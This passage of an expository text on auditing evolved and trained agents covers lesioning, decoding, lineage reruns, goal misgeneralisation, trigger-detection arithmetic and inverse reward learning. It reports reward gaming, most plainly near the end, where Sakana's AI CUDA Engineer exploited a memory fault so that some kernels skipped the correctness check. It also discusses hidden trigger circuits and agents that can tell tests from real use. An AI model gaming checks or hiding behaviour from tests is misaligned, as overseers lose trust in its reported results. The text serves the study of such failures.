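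Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, covering about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. The inhibitory connection had the highest value of any connection. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although removing it alone had made no particular difference. Neuron 0 moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this rise to the neuron's inhibitory connection, but that explains the connection's rank better than the neuron's, because removing the neuron also removes the activity that needs inhibiting.

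Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed them most tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation. An auditor who used only single lesions might mistake this agreement for evidence for the single-lesion ranking.

The network's most important connection cancels the effect of another connection that evolution could have removed instead, so its high Shapley value is little evidence of what the player pursues. Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which games it could still start. Some transistors seemed specific to certain games only because those games needed the simple operation each one performed.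 Likewise, if a robot stops reaching food after a lesion, the missing part may have handled only steering.

### Decoding and the measure R

Decoding, unlike lesioning, leaves the agent intact. A researcher records the agent's internal states as it acts, then trains a classifier to predict some fact about its surroundings from those states. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the states carry information about that fact.

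Much of this information may simply be a copy of what the sensors detect at that moment. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, therefore proposed a measure that excludes it:

R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

E stands for the state of the environment, M for the states of the agent's hidden and motor nodes, and S for its sensor readings. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose possible states have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. R is therefore how much knowing the agent's internal states reduces the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the sensor readings are known. For a camera, whose internal states depend only on its sensor, R is zero.

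Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the current sensor readings don't indicate which, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a memory node always records the direction correctly, no uncertainty remains and R is 1 bit. If the node is correct three times out of four, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and R is 0.19 bits.

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in agents that caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones. The blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and each agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified the block's size, so the agents had to combine readings from different moments. The researchers evolved Markov Brains and neural networks, each with 16 nodes, using 200 runs per type and 10,000 generations per run. Eighteen of the Markov Brain runs produced a perfect agent. No neural network was perfect,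 but the best handled 77 of the 80 test blocks correctly.

R rose in both the Markov Brains and the neural networks as they evolved. At the end of the runs, R and fitness had a correlation of 0.55 in the Markov Brains but no significant correlation in the neural networks.

Albantakis puts R at about 0.6 bits in agents of this kind. A single memory node that recorded one left-or-right fact correctly about 92 per cent of the time would provide that much. She concludes that the agents needed little information about block categories beyond what their sensors provided. The value of R also depends on the timing of the measurement. Marstaller and colleagues found that the agents' internal states carried more information about the environment as it was two steps earlier than about its present state.

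R also depends on which features the researchers include in E. Marstaller and colleagues used four: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, its size, and its direction. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters. In the arena where the lamp always hangs above the food, "food on the left" and "lamp on the left" are true at the same moments, so any decoder would find as much information about one as about the other, even in a robot with no food sensor.

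Even when the list contains the right feature, the agent may not use the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the agent's goals, the information is in a format that other parts of the agent can use, and those parts actually use it. A rat searching a maze for food might have brain states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help its search. The retina's signals contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain must process the signals further before it can easily use that information.

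A powerful classifier can extract information that the agent's own neurons could not, so researchers often use only linear decoders, which take weighted sums of the recorded activity. If a linear decoder succeeds, the information is in a convenient format, but it may still have no effect on behaviour. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) points out that an agent might represent an approaching threat and not respond to it, and that another might achieve high fitness using its sensors alone.

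Combining decoding with lesions can show whether an agent uses the information decoded from its activity. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) looked for nodes that pass information from a network's inputs to its outputs when it classifies numerals, and then knocked those nodes out. Larger groups of nodes tend to carry more information and to cause more damage when removed, so the analysis had to separate the effect of information from the effect of size. The amount of information a group relayed predicted the damage much better than its size did.

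### Ancestors, knockouts and reruns

Auditors can lesion and record from any network, but for an evolved agent they may also have a complete set of ancestors. Marstaller and colleagues traced the best agent of each run back to the random genome it came from. They could do this because their search did not use crossover, so every agent had a single parent. The foraging experiments did use crossover, so an auditor would have to follow a branching family tree and work out which parent supplied each connection.

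They calculated R for each important node in every ancestor of one perfect Markov Brain. Some nodes carried information about one feature and others about several, and these roles changed over the generations. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018) reports on 400 populations evolved for each of three types of network, and follows R over the generations in 30 randomly chosen cases that ended in optimal performance. In Markov Brains, particular hidden nodes came to hold information about the direction of movement early in evolution. The other two types, both recurrent neural networks, spread their information much more widely, so it would be harder to tell when any one part acquired its role.

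In the best-known study of a digital lineage, *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved small computer programs that copied themselves and competed for processor time. Programs received extra time for performing logic operations, the hardest of which, EQU, identifies the bits where two numbers match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was.

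The first programs to perform such complex functions differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations, some of which had been harmful when they first appeared. An auditor therefore can't assume that every change in a successful lineage was an improvement. Lenski and colleagues also found that no particular intermediate stage was essential.

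Knockouts can show which changes helped. In the lamp arena, an auditor could take the first robot with a connection from light sensor to wheel, remove the connection, and rerun the robot's original trials. A large drop in score would be strong evidence of selection for the connection. The auditor could then repeat the test on later ancestors. If removing the food sensor's connection did not affect the scores of the first robots that had it, but lowered the scores of robots two hundred generations later, the connection would have spread as a by-product and become useful afterwards.

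An auditor can also restart evolution from a saved ancestor, as Lenski has done with bacteria in a separate experiment. National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes how his group freezes samples from twelve evolving flasks of *E. coli* every 500 generations and can thaw them for comparison. The bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski let ancestors from different dates evolve again, and reported in 2008 that the ability reappeared only among descendants of the later ancestors. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that the ability depended on the population's earlier genetic history. Two populations may be about equally fit and behave alike, yet differ in what they can evolve next.

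Such reruns are much easier with simulated agents. An auditor might restart the lamp experiment a hundred times from generation 10, with different random numbers each time. If nearly every run ended with robots that relied on the light sensor, the arena would strongly favour that solution. If only half did, chance would have played a larger part, and robots from another run might need a separate explanation.

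All this requires good records. *Phylotrack* (2024) is a software library that records exactly which replicator descended from which in almost any digital population, provided that each has a single parent. Exact records are harder to keep when a search runs on many processors. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) covers an alternative called hereditary stratigraphy, in which each genome carries inherited markers that researchers can later use to estimate when two lineages separated. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) compares the two methods and concludes that each works better in some circumstances. Knockouts and reruns also require the ancestors' genomes and the trials in which they were scored.

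An auditor can use these records to find out why evolution kept a part. In the lamp robot, a part might have been kept because it led earlier robots to food by way of the light. The records cannot show whether the finished robot would leave a lamp with no food beneath it, because no ancestor ever encountered one.

### A contribution is always to a chosen measure

In Shapley's formula, v is whatever score the auditor chooses, and a different score can give the same part a different value. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had destroyed combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached the source of an attractive chemical. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and a statistical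 model predicted the rest. One pair of neurons, called ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average the worms reached the chemical more often without it.

Other experiments show that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. This measure didn't count that benefit, so by this measure alone, ASH is a defect. Similarly, the charge stored in neuron 1 of the agent that counts to seven contributed to the agent's overall fitness but not to counting.

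A circuit for a hidden goal could be missed in the same way. If the lamp robot had a corner-seeking circuit that worked only in the dark, the circuit's Shapley value in a lit arena would be zero. The textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* notes that researchers can use Shapley values to prune elements that contribute little, and such pruning would delete this circuit.

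Using several measures helps only if they can give different results. Let v_F(S) be the number of times the robot touches food when only the parts in S are intact, and v_L(S) the number of times it reaches the spot under the lamp. The lamp hangs directly above the food in every trial, so even a badly damaged robot that reaches one also reaches the other. This means that

v_F(S) = v_L(S) for every S,

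and every difference in Shapley's formula is the same for both measures. Each part therefore contributes exactly as much to reaching the light as to reaching food. The interaction terms are identical too, so testing more combinations of lesions would not help.

Removing sensors would also fail to distinguish a light-seeker from a food-seeker that used the lamp as its only cue from a distance. Both would fail without their light sensors but score normally without the food sensor, because the lamp would still lead them to food.

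Lesions can separate two objectives when only the agent's own behaviour makes them coincide. In the original foraging arena, grazing in the south-western corner and grazing after a meal look much the same. An auditor could fix the smell probe at its reading for poison, so that the agent no longer detected food. An agent that relied on its position should still settle in the corner, while one that relied on its last meal should keep exploring. But in the lamp arena, no change inside the robot can separate the light from the food, so the auditor has to move the lamp.

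## Testing the agent in situations it was not selected in

Moving the lamp helps because it creates a situation in which a food-seeker and a light-seeker behave differently. Let S be the set of scored situations, and let π(s) stand for what controller π does in situation s. The fitness function F depends only on π(s) for the situations in S. If two controllers π₁ and π₂ act alike in all of these, then

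F(π₁) = F(π₂),

whatever either would do elsewhere. Selection cannot favour one over the other, and an auditor who repeats the scored trials will never tell them apart.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the same problem in terms of objectives. They compare a true goal R with a proxy goal R̃. A situation θ is non-distinguishing if

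arg max V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ arg max V^R(π; θ),

where V is the expected score and each arg max is the set of controllers that score best. In words, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. In a distinguishing situation, some best way of pursuing the proxy does badly by the true goal.

Agents can earn the same score while behaving differently, and an auditor can use that difference. Suppose two pieces of food lie equally far from the robot and the lamp hangs over one of them. A light-seeker goes to the lit piece and gets full marks, so selection doesn't penalize it. A food-seeker that can sense both pieces and ignores the light would take the unlit one about half the time. Recording which piece the robot takes can therefore give an auditor evidence about its objective that the scores don't provide.

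A proxy can also survive selection when it differs from the goal in some trials. Suppose the lamp hangs away from the food in a fraction α of trials, and each trial scores between 0 and 1 point. A light-seeker loses at most one point in each of those trials, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a search accepts any agent within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, the search may return an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. With the lamp displaced in one trial in a hundred, a search that can't detect differences of 0.01 in average score could end with a light-seeker. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which controllers the search tends to find.

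### Designing a test that separates two objectives

To design a separating test, an auditor lists the candidate objectives, predicts how an agent pursuing each one would behave, and changes the arena until the predictions differ. The table gives an example with three robots that would all have scored well if the lamp and food had been in the same corner in every trial.

| Change to the arena | Seeks food, uses light as a cue | Seeks light | Drives a fixed route |
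|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp in a new corner, food a short way from it | Goes to the lamp, then to the food | Goes to the lamp and stays | Goes to the old corner |
| Lamp in a new corner, no food | Goes to the lamp, then may search | Goes to the lamp and stays | Goes to the old corner |
| Lamp off, food in the old corner | Wanders until it senses food | Wanders and ignores food | Goes to the food |

Removing the food may not reveal whether a robot seeks light or food. Food always lay under the lamp in the scored trials, so the ability to leave an empty spot gave no ancestor an advantage. A robot that waits under the lamp may be seeking light, or it may be seeking food but have no routine for searching further. Putting food within range of the food sensor avoids this problem, provided the sensor can influence the wheels.

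The round arena at Sussex needs a different change. From the middle of the floor, the top of the wall is at an angle of about arctan(2h/d), where h is the wall's height and d is the floor's diameter. If d is four times h, the angle is 27 degrees. Doubling both keeps the angle the same, so the centre looks as bright as before, and a robot that seeks that brightness will do as well as one that seeks the centre. Halving only the wall's height reduces the angle to 14 degrees, so the two robots will behave differently. The enlarged arena is still worth running as a control, because a robot that fails there too may be unable to cope with longer distances. Both controllers that Cliff and colleagues analysed should fail the low-wall test, C1 by driving on through the centre and C2 by circling before it gets there.

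### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known tests of this sort used agents trained by gradient descent to play simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation no longer does anything sensible, from **goal misgeneralisation**, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

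In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went after them anywhere.

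An agent that ignores the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to lie. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these objectives by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so "move right" described its objective better.

The same test exposed a mismatch inside the agent. The agent had a critic, which scored situations and guided learning, much like the evaluation networks in Ackley and Littman's agents. The critic gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on the scores. An auditor who examined only these scores would have reported that the agent sought the wall.

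Agents in other games also learned proxies. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the reward could not have taught it to prefer either. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a smaller maze, where even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. Auditors who count such choices should therefore compare them with the choices of an agent moving at random.

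In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the experimenters tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

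Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether a controller had a wrong goal or lacked skill. For each path through a small grid, they compared the probability that an agent heading for some square would take it with the probability that a mechanical rule would produce it. When a controller went to the goal's old position, its path was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a mechanical rule. When a controller had memorised one route and moved at random from a new starting point, the probability that it was an agent was only 7 per cent. The method becomes unmanageable in larger environments, but an auditor can reason in the same way without the numbers. For example, a robot that steers round a box to reach its old feeding corner is pursuing that corner, while one that spins against a wall gives little evidence of pursuing anything.

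### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) combined behavioural tests with inspection of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. The network had 3.5 million parameters and fifteen convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

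When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three was larger.

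The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. A planner trying to reach the cheese as soon as possible would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, but they think the network goes to the cheese partly because it looks close. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. If an auditor had tested it only in mazes with cheese nearby, it would have seemed to seek cheese reliably.

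They then examined the network's activity about halfway through its layers, where 128 channels each hold a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. They identified by eye eleven channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To see whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in all eleven with activity from a different maze. The replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

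The channels therefore influence the mouse largely through the position of the cheese, though they must carry something else too. The effect was much smaller when averaged over every square in the mazes. Replacement activity from a maze with randomly placed cheese shifted the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26 per cent, and activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place shifted them by 0.88 per cent. Replacing eleven other channels, chosen at random, shifted them by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent.

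Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by editing the network's activations. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids, in channel 55, often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Placing real cheese at the target worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracked cheese in ways they hadn't found. An auditor who silenced the eleven channels would therefore probably not remove all of the mouse's cheese-seeking.

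In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference didn't make it seek cheese more strongly. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference strengthened the mouse's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it had no clear effect. The researchers could apply both successful edits at once, so the cheese and the corner may influence the network through partly separate routes.

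### Searching for situations that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often training has to include distinguishing situations. They built three grid worlds, two with cheese and one with keys and chests, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent in two of the worlds and 1 per cent in the other.

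They compared this with training in which an adversary chooses the levels. The adversary looks for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all controllers π′. A capable proxy-seeker has little regret where the proxy and the goal coincide and a lot where they come apart, so the adversary keeps returning to the levels that separate them. An agent that came within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret would, they prove, also score within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

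The practical methods were less reliable than the theorem implies. In the world with cheese in the corner, they worked when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, but failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. An adversary that could edit levels to create distinguishing ones succeeded even when the original set had none. In the world with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's past results and estimated it poorly.

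An auditor can use the same kind of search on a finished agent, looking for arenas where its score is furthest below the best possible score. The search should soon find arenas that expose a light-seeker if it can move the lamp and the food separately, but it never will if it can change only the size of the room. This method also assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, that the scoring rule is right in the new arenas.

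Recent tests of evolved agents in new situations mostly count successes. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the controllers and the environments meant to defeat them. The controllers also did well on standard grid puzzles not used in their evolution, but these were simpler versions of the same task, with at most one key and one locked door. To test whether a controller pursues keys for their own sake, an auditor could add keys that open nothing. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) evolved coding agents that solved 72.1 per cent of one set of programming tasks and 96.7 per cent of another. They also beat a rival method's agents on tasks held back from the search. An agent that aims to repair a program and one that aims to make the program's tests pass would get the same result wherever the tests catch every bad repair.

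Success on several objectives is equally hard to interpret, as with the card-table controller in *Habitats* that beat other controllers on their own rewards. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds that researchers usually test self-evolving agents once and don't check whether the agents' skills in other domains decline as they evolve. The findings of an audit of one generation may therefore not hold for its descendants.

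Older experiments are more informative about objectives because they put evolved agents in situations where rival explanations of the agents' behavior predicted different results. Beer tested an agent with diamonds of unusual width, and the foraging experiments relocated the food zone.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Random testing has a limit of its own, even if the tests are as varied as the situations the agent will meet in use. Suppose a circuit drives the robot into a corner whenever some condition holds, and the condition holds in a fraction p of situations. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

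(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test has a probability p of 0.001 of including the trigger, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000, tests. For small p, the number needed is roughly 3/p.

| Share of situations with the trigger | Chance that 8 tests miss it | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for 95% detection |
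|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 29,956 |

Cliff and colleagues tested each candidate eight times and kept only the lowest score. This penalises a single failure severely, but only if the failure occurs during testing. A situation that arises in 1 per cent of tests is absent from about 92 per cent of these evaluations. Over 100 generations, a lineage goes through 800 tests and is almost certain to meet the situation. But in any one generation, only about 8 per cent of candidates with a circuit that fails in that situation will meet it, so the circuit may still spread if it helps a little in ordinary tests.

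If 1,000 random tests reveal no triggers, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that any remaining trigger occurs in no more than about 0.3 per cent of situations. A robot that later faced 100,000 situations could still meet such a trigger about 300 times.

Those figures assume that the auditor notices the behaviour whenever the trigger occurs. If the behaviour is visible only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many tests. A trigger that combines several conditions can require far more. If the circuit needs both darkness and a low battery, and each occurs independently in one situation in a hundred, p is 0.0001. Testing can't reveal a trigger that never occurs in the tests, and the formula doesn't apply to an agent that can tell a test from ordinary use.

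Auditors can do much better by making rare conditions common. If they list twenty conditions that might matter, such as darkness or a low battery, and toss a coin for each one before every trial, any particular pair of settings will come up in about a quarter of the trials. There are 760 such pairs, and 34 trials have a better than 95 per cent chance of covering them all. The difficulty is knowing which conditions to list, and tracing the circuit can help with that.

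### What behaviour leaves open

Even an auditor who could watch an agent in every possible situation couldn't tell from its behaviour alone which reward it was pursuing. This problem is known from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell observed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. The extreme case, as Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, which makes any behaviour optimal.

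Other rewards fit the behaviour equally well but look quite different. Take a reward R(s, s′) for moving from state s to state s′, give every state a number Φ(s), and define

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a long run the added terms cancel one another and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on nothing but the starting state. If R pays for food and Φ measures brightness, R′ seems to pay the robot for approaching the lamp and charge it for moving away. Yet the same behaviour is best under both, wherever the auditor puts the lamp.

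*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward do not affect behaviour. An agent that makes larger mistakes less often reveals more about its reward than one that makes none. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value and β measures how consistently the agent chooses better actions. If it chooses one of two actions 73 per cent of the time, their values differ by 1/β. A perfect agent would always choose the better action, which reveals which value is higher but not by how much. Additions to the reward like Φ cannot be detected in either case.

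Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still be useless in another. The inferred reward may assign any value to an action whose effects differ between the two environments. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the set of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if an agent's choices keep a certain kind of randomness, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

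These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Any reward then fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. It is also possible to reverse both signs. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then

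(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser. A robot that perfectly maximises its contact with food would make the same moves in any arena as one that perfectly minimises the negative of that contact.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out a planner and reward with both signs reversed, or a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the two signs takes only a few extra symbols, and a planner that ignores its reward needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain anyway. They argue that the explanations people find reasonable are usually longer. They think an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

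The reversed signs make little difference to an auditor, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour and both robots pursue food in the ordinary sense. They would matter if something later changed the planner but not the reward. For example, if further evolution made the minimiser maximise the same stored numbers, the robot would start avoiding food.

An agent's beliefs are a more common source of confusion, as with a robot that drives to the lamp because it expects food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can usually guess an animal's drives and so infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but a language model's drives and beliefs are both uncertain. One proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs a model of the world that matches all observations so far but gives extreme outcomes in unobserved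 cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's actions against both its internal beliefs and the facts.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, an auditor of an evolved agent can inspect its controller. Batali and Grundy's planning agents usually take the action whose predicted result scores highest, and an auditor who knows this can rule out the possibility that they are minimising the score. But the auditor's other assumptions about how the agent plans must also be correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which wrong assumptions about how an agent plans led to large errors in the inferred reward. Similarly, an auditor who assumed that Batali and Grundy's agent with the faulty model correctly predicted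 the results of its moves would misjudge which states it valued.

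## Reading evolved programs and prompts

Some evolved controllers are text, either program code or English instructions. An auditor can read such a controller without recording from it or lesioning it, and may find the trick that raised its score written out in full. But the text may contain lines that do nothing, and its effects may depend on things outside it.

### How programs evolve and gather surplus code

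Genetic programming is evolutionary search applied to programs. In its classic form, each program is a tree of operations on the agent's inputs. Crossover cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another, and mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one.

Over the generations, the trees tend to grow much faster than their scores improve. Researchers call this growth **bloat**. Much of the extra code has no effect. A program for the lamp robot might contain the line

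right wheel = left light + food × (left light − left light).

The bracket is always zero, so the food reading never affects the wheel. An auditor who searched the program for the food sensor would find it and might wrongly conclude that the robot responds to food.

One explanation for bloat is that surplus code protects a program's offspring. If crossover cuts into a branch that does nothing, the offspring works as well as its parent. Experimenters limit bloat by capping the size of programs or deducting points for length. They can also remove surplus code from a finished program by simplifying its expressions, or by deleting branches one at a time and checking whether the output changes.

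Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, kept their programs small by fixing the length of the genome. Each genome described forty nodes with four numbers each. Two numbers specified the node's inputs, one specified its function from a list (such as average or maximum), and one set a parameter. The program received the red, green and blue layers of the screen. Other genes determined which node supplied the value of each joystick action, and the player took the action with the highest value. In each generation, the search made nine mutated copies of the best program so far and replaced it with a copy if one scored at least as well.

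Usually only a few of the forty nodes affected the output. Wilson and colleagues found them by following the connections backwards from the outputs and discarding the rest. The discarded "junk" nodes still help the search, because mutations can change them without lowering the score, and a later mutation may connect them to the outputs.

### A player that ignores the screen

In the shooting game Centipede, one program from early in a run had only one working action, moving down and left while firing. Every other action was connected to nothing or to a constant zero. The player therefore went to the bottom left corner, where few enemies could reach it, and kept firing. Wilson and colleagues report that this earned a high score without using the screen at all. Programs from later generations used the screen to dodge enemies, but most then went back to the same routine.

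The code shows that nothing on the screen can change what this player does, so the player cannot be seeking a safe place to shoot from, although it might look that way to someone watching. An auditor can establish this in a minute by reading the stripped program, but could not have done so from any number of ordinary games.

The best programs for Kung-Fu Master averaged 57,400 points, against 22,736 for a professional human tester. The one that Wilson and colleagues analysed mostly repeated a crouching punch, with some sideways steps. It usually chose the punch from the average value of one layer of the screen. One of the researchers repeated the punch by hand and scored better than when playing normally.

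The published diagram of this player leaves out the actions it never took and the code leading to them. Omitting these carries the same risk as deleting C2's silent unit 6, since the player might choose an unused action on an unfamiliar screen. The Centipede player, however, could never choose its unused actions, because their values were fixed at zero.

Function names can also mislead. Wilson and colleagues found that evolved programs sometimes produced a constant by giving a function inputs outside its valid range. A node named for a calculation may therefore only supply a constant.

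### Rules and networks in the same world

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo hoped that rules would be easier to read than neural networks when they reran Ackley and Littman's world with both. Each of their rule-based agents chose its moves with two rules, tried in order. A rule has a gate, which takes a weighted sum of all 28 inputs, subtracts a threshold and converts the result to a number g between 0 and 1. It also has a set of preferences among the moves. The second rule gets a share of whatever influence the first leaves over:

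influence of rule 1 = g₁, influence of rule 2 = g₂(1 − g₁).

If g₁ is 0.6 and g₂ is 0.5, the two rules have influences of 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent's move depends on both. Such rules are much harder to read than "if a predator is near, climb a tree". The two gates contain 56 weights, as many as the network they replaced, which connected 28 inputs to two output neurons. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call the rules more interpretable only "in principle".

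The evidence on survival is much stronger. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rule-based populations' lead runs from 180 to 223 steps. Rule-based agents that only learned lasted 74 steps longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved. An experimenter who chose rules for this world would therefore lose nothing in performance, but would probably have to restrict each gate to a few inputs to make the agents much easier to read.

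### Letting a language model propose the changes

In recent systems, such as the one that evolved fluid controllers, a language model proposes the changes and an automatic scorer selects among them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models this way to improve algorithms.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the method to coding agents that modify their own code. The search starts with one agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems,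 rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model's weights did not change, so the gain came from the code around it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. An auditor of such a system would have to consider that a feature may have spread because it helped later agents.

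Changes made by a language model are easier to read than random ones because they usually come with comments and sensible names. But the comments don't affect the score, so the reason given for a change may differ from the reason it survived.

### GPU code that passed without doing the work

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI credited the user, @main_horse, and confirmed that the exploit had let some kernels avoid the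 correctness check.

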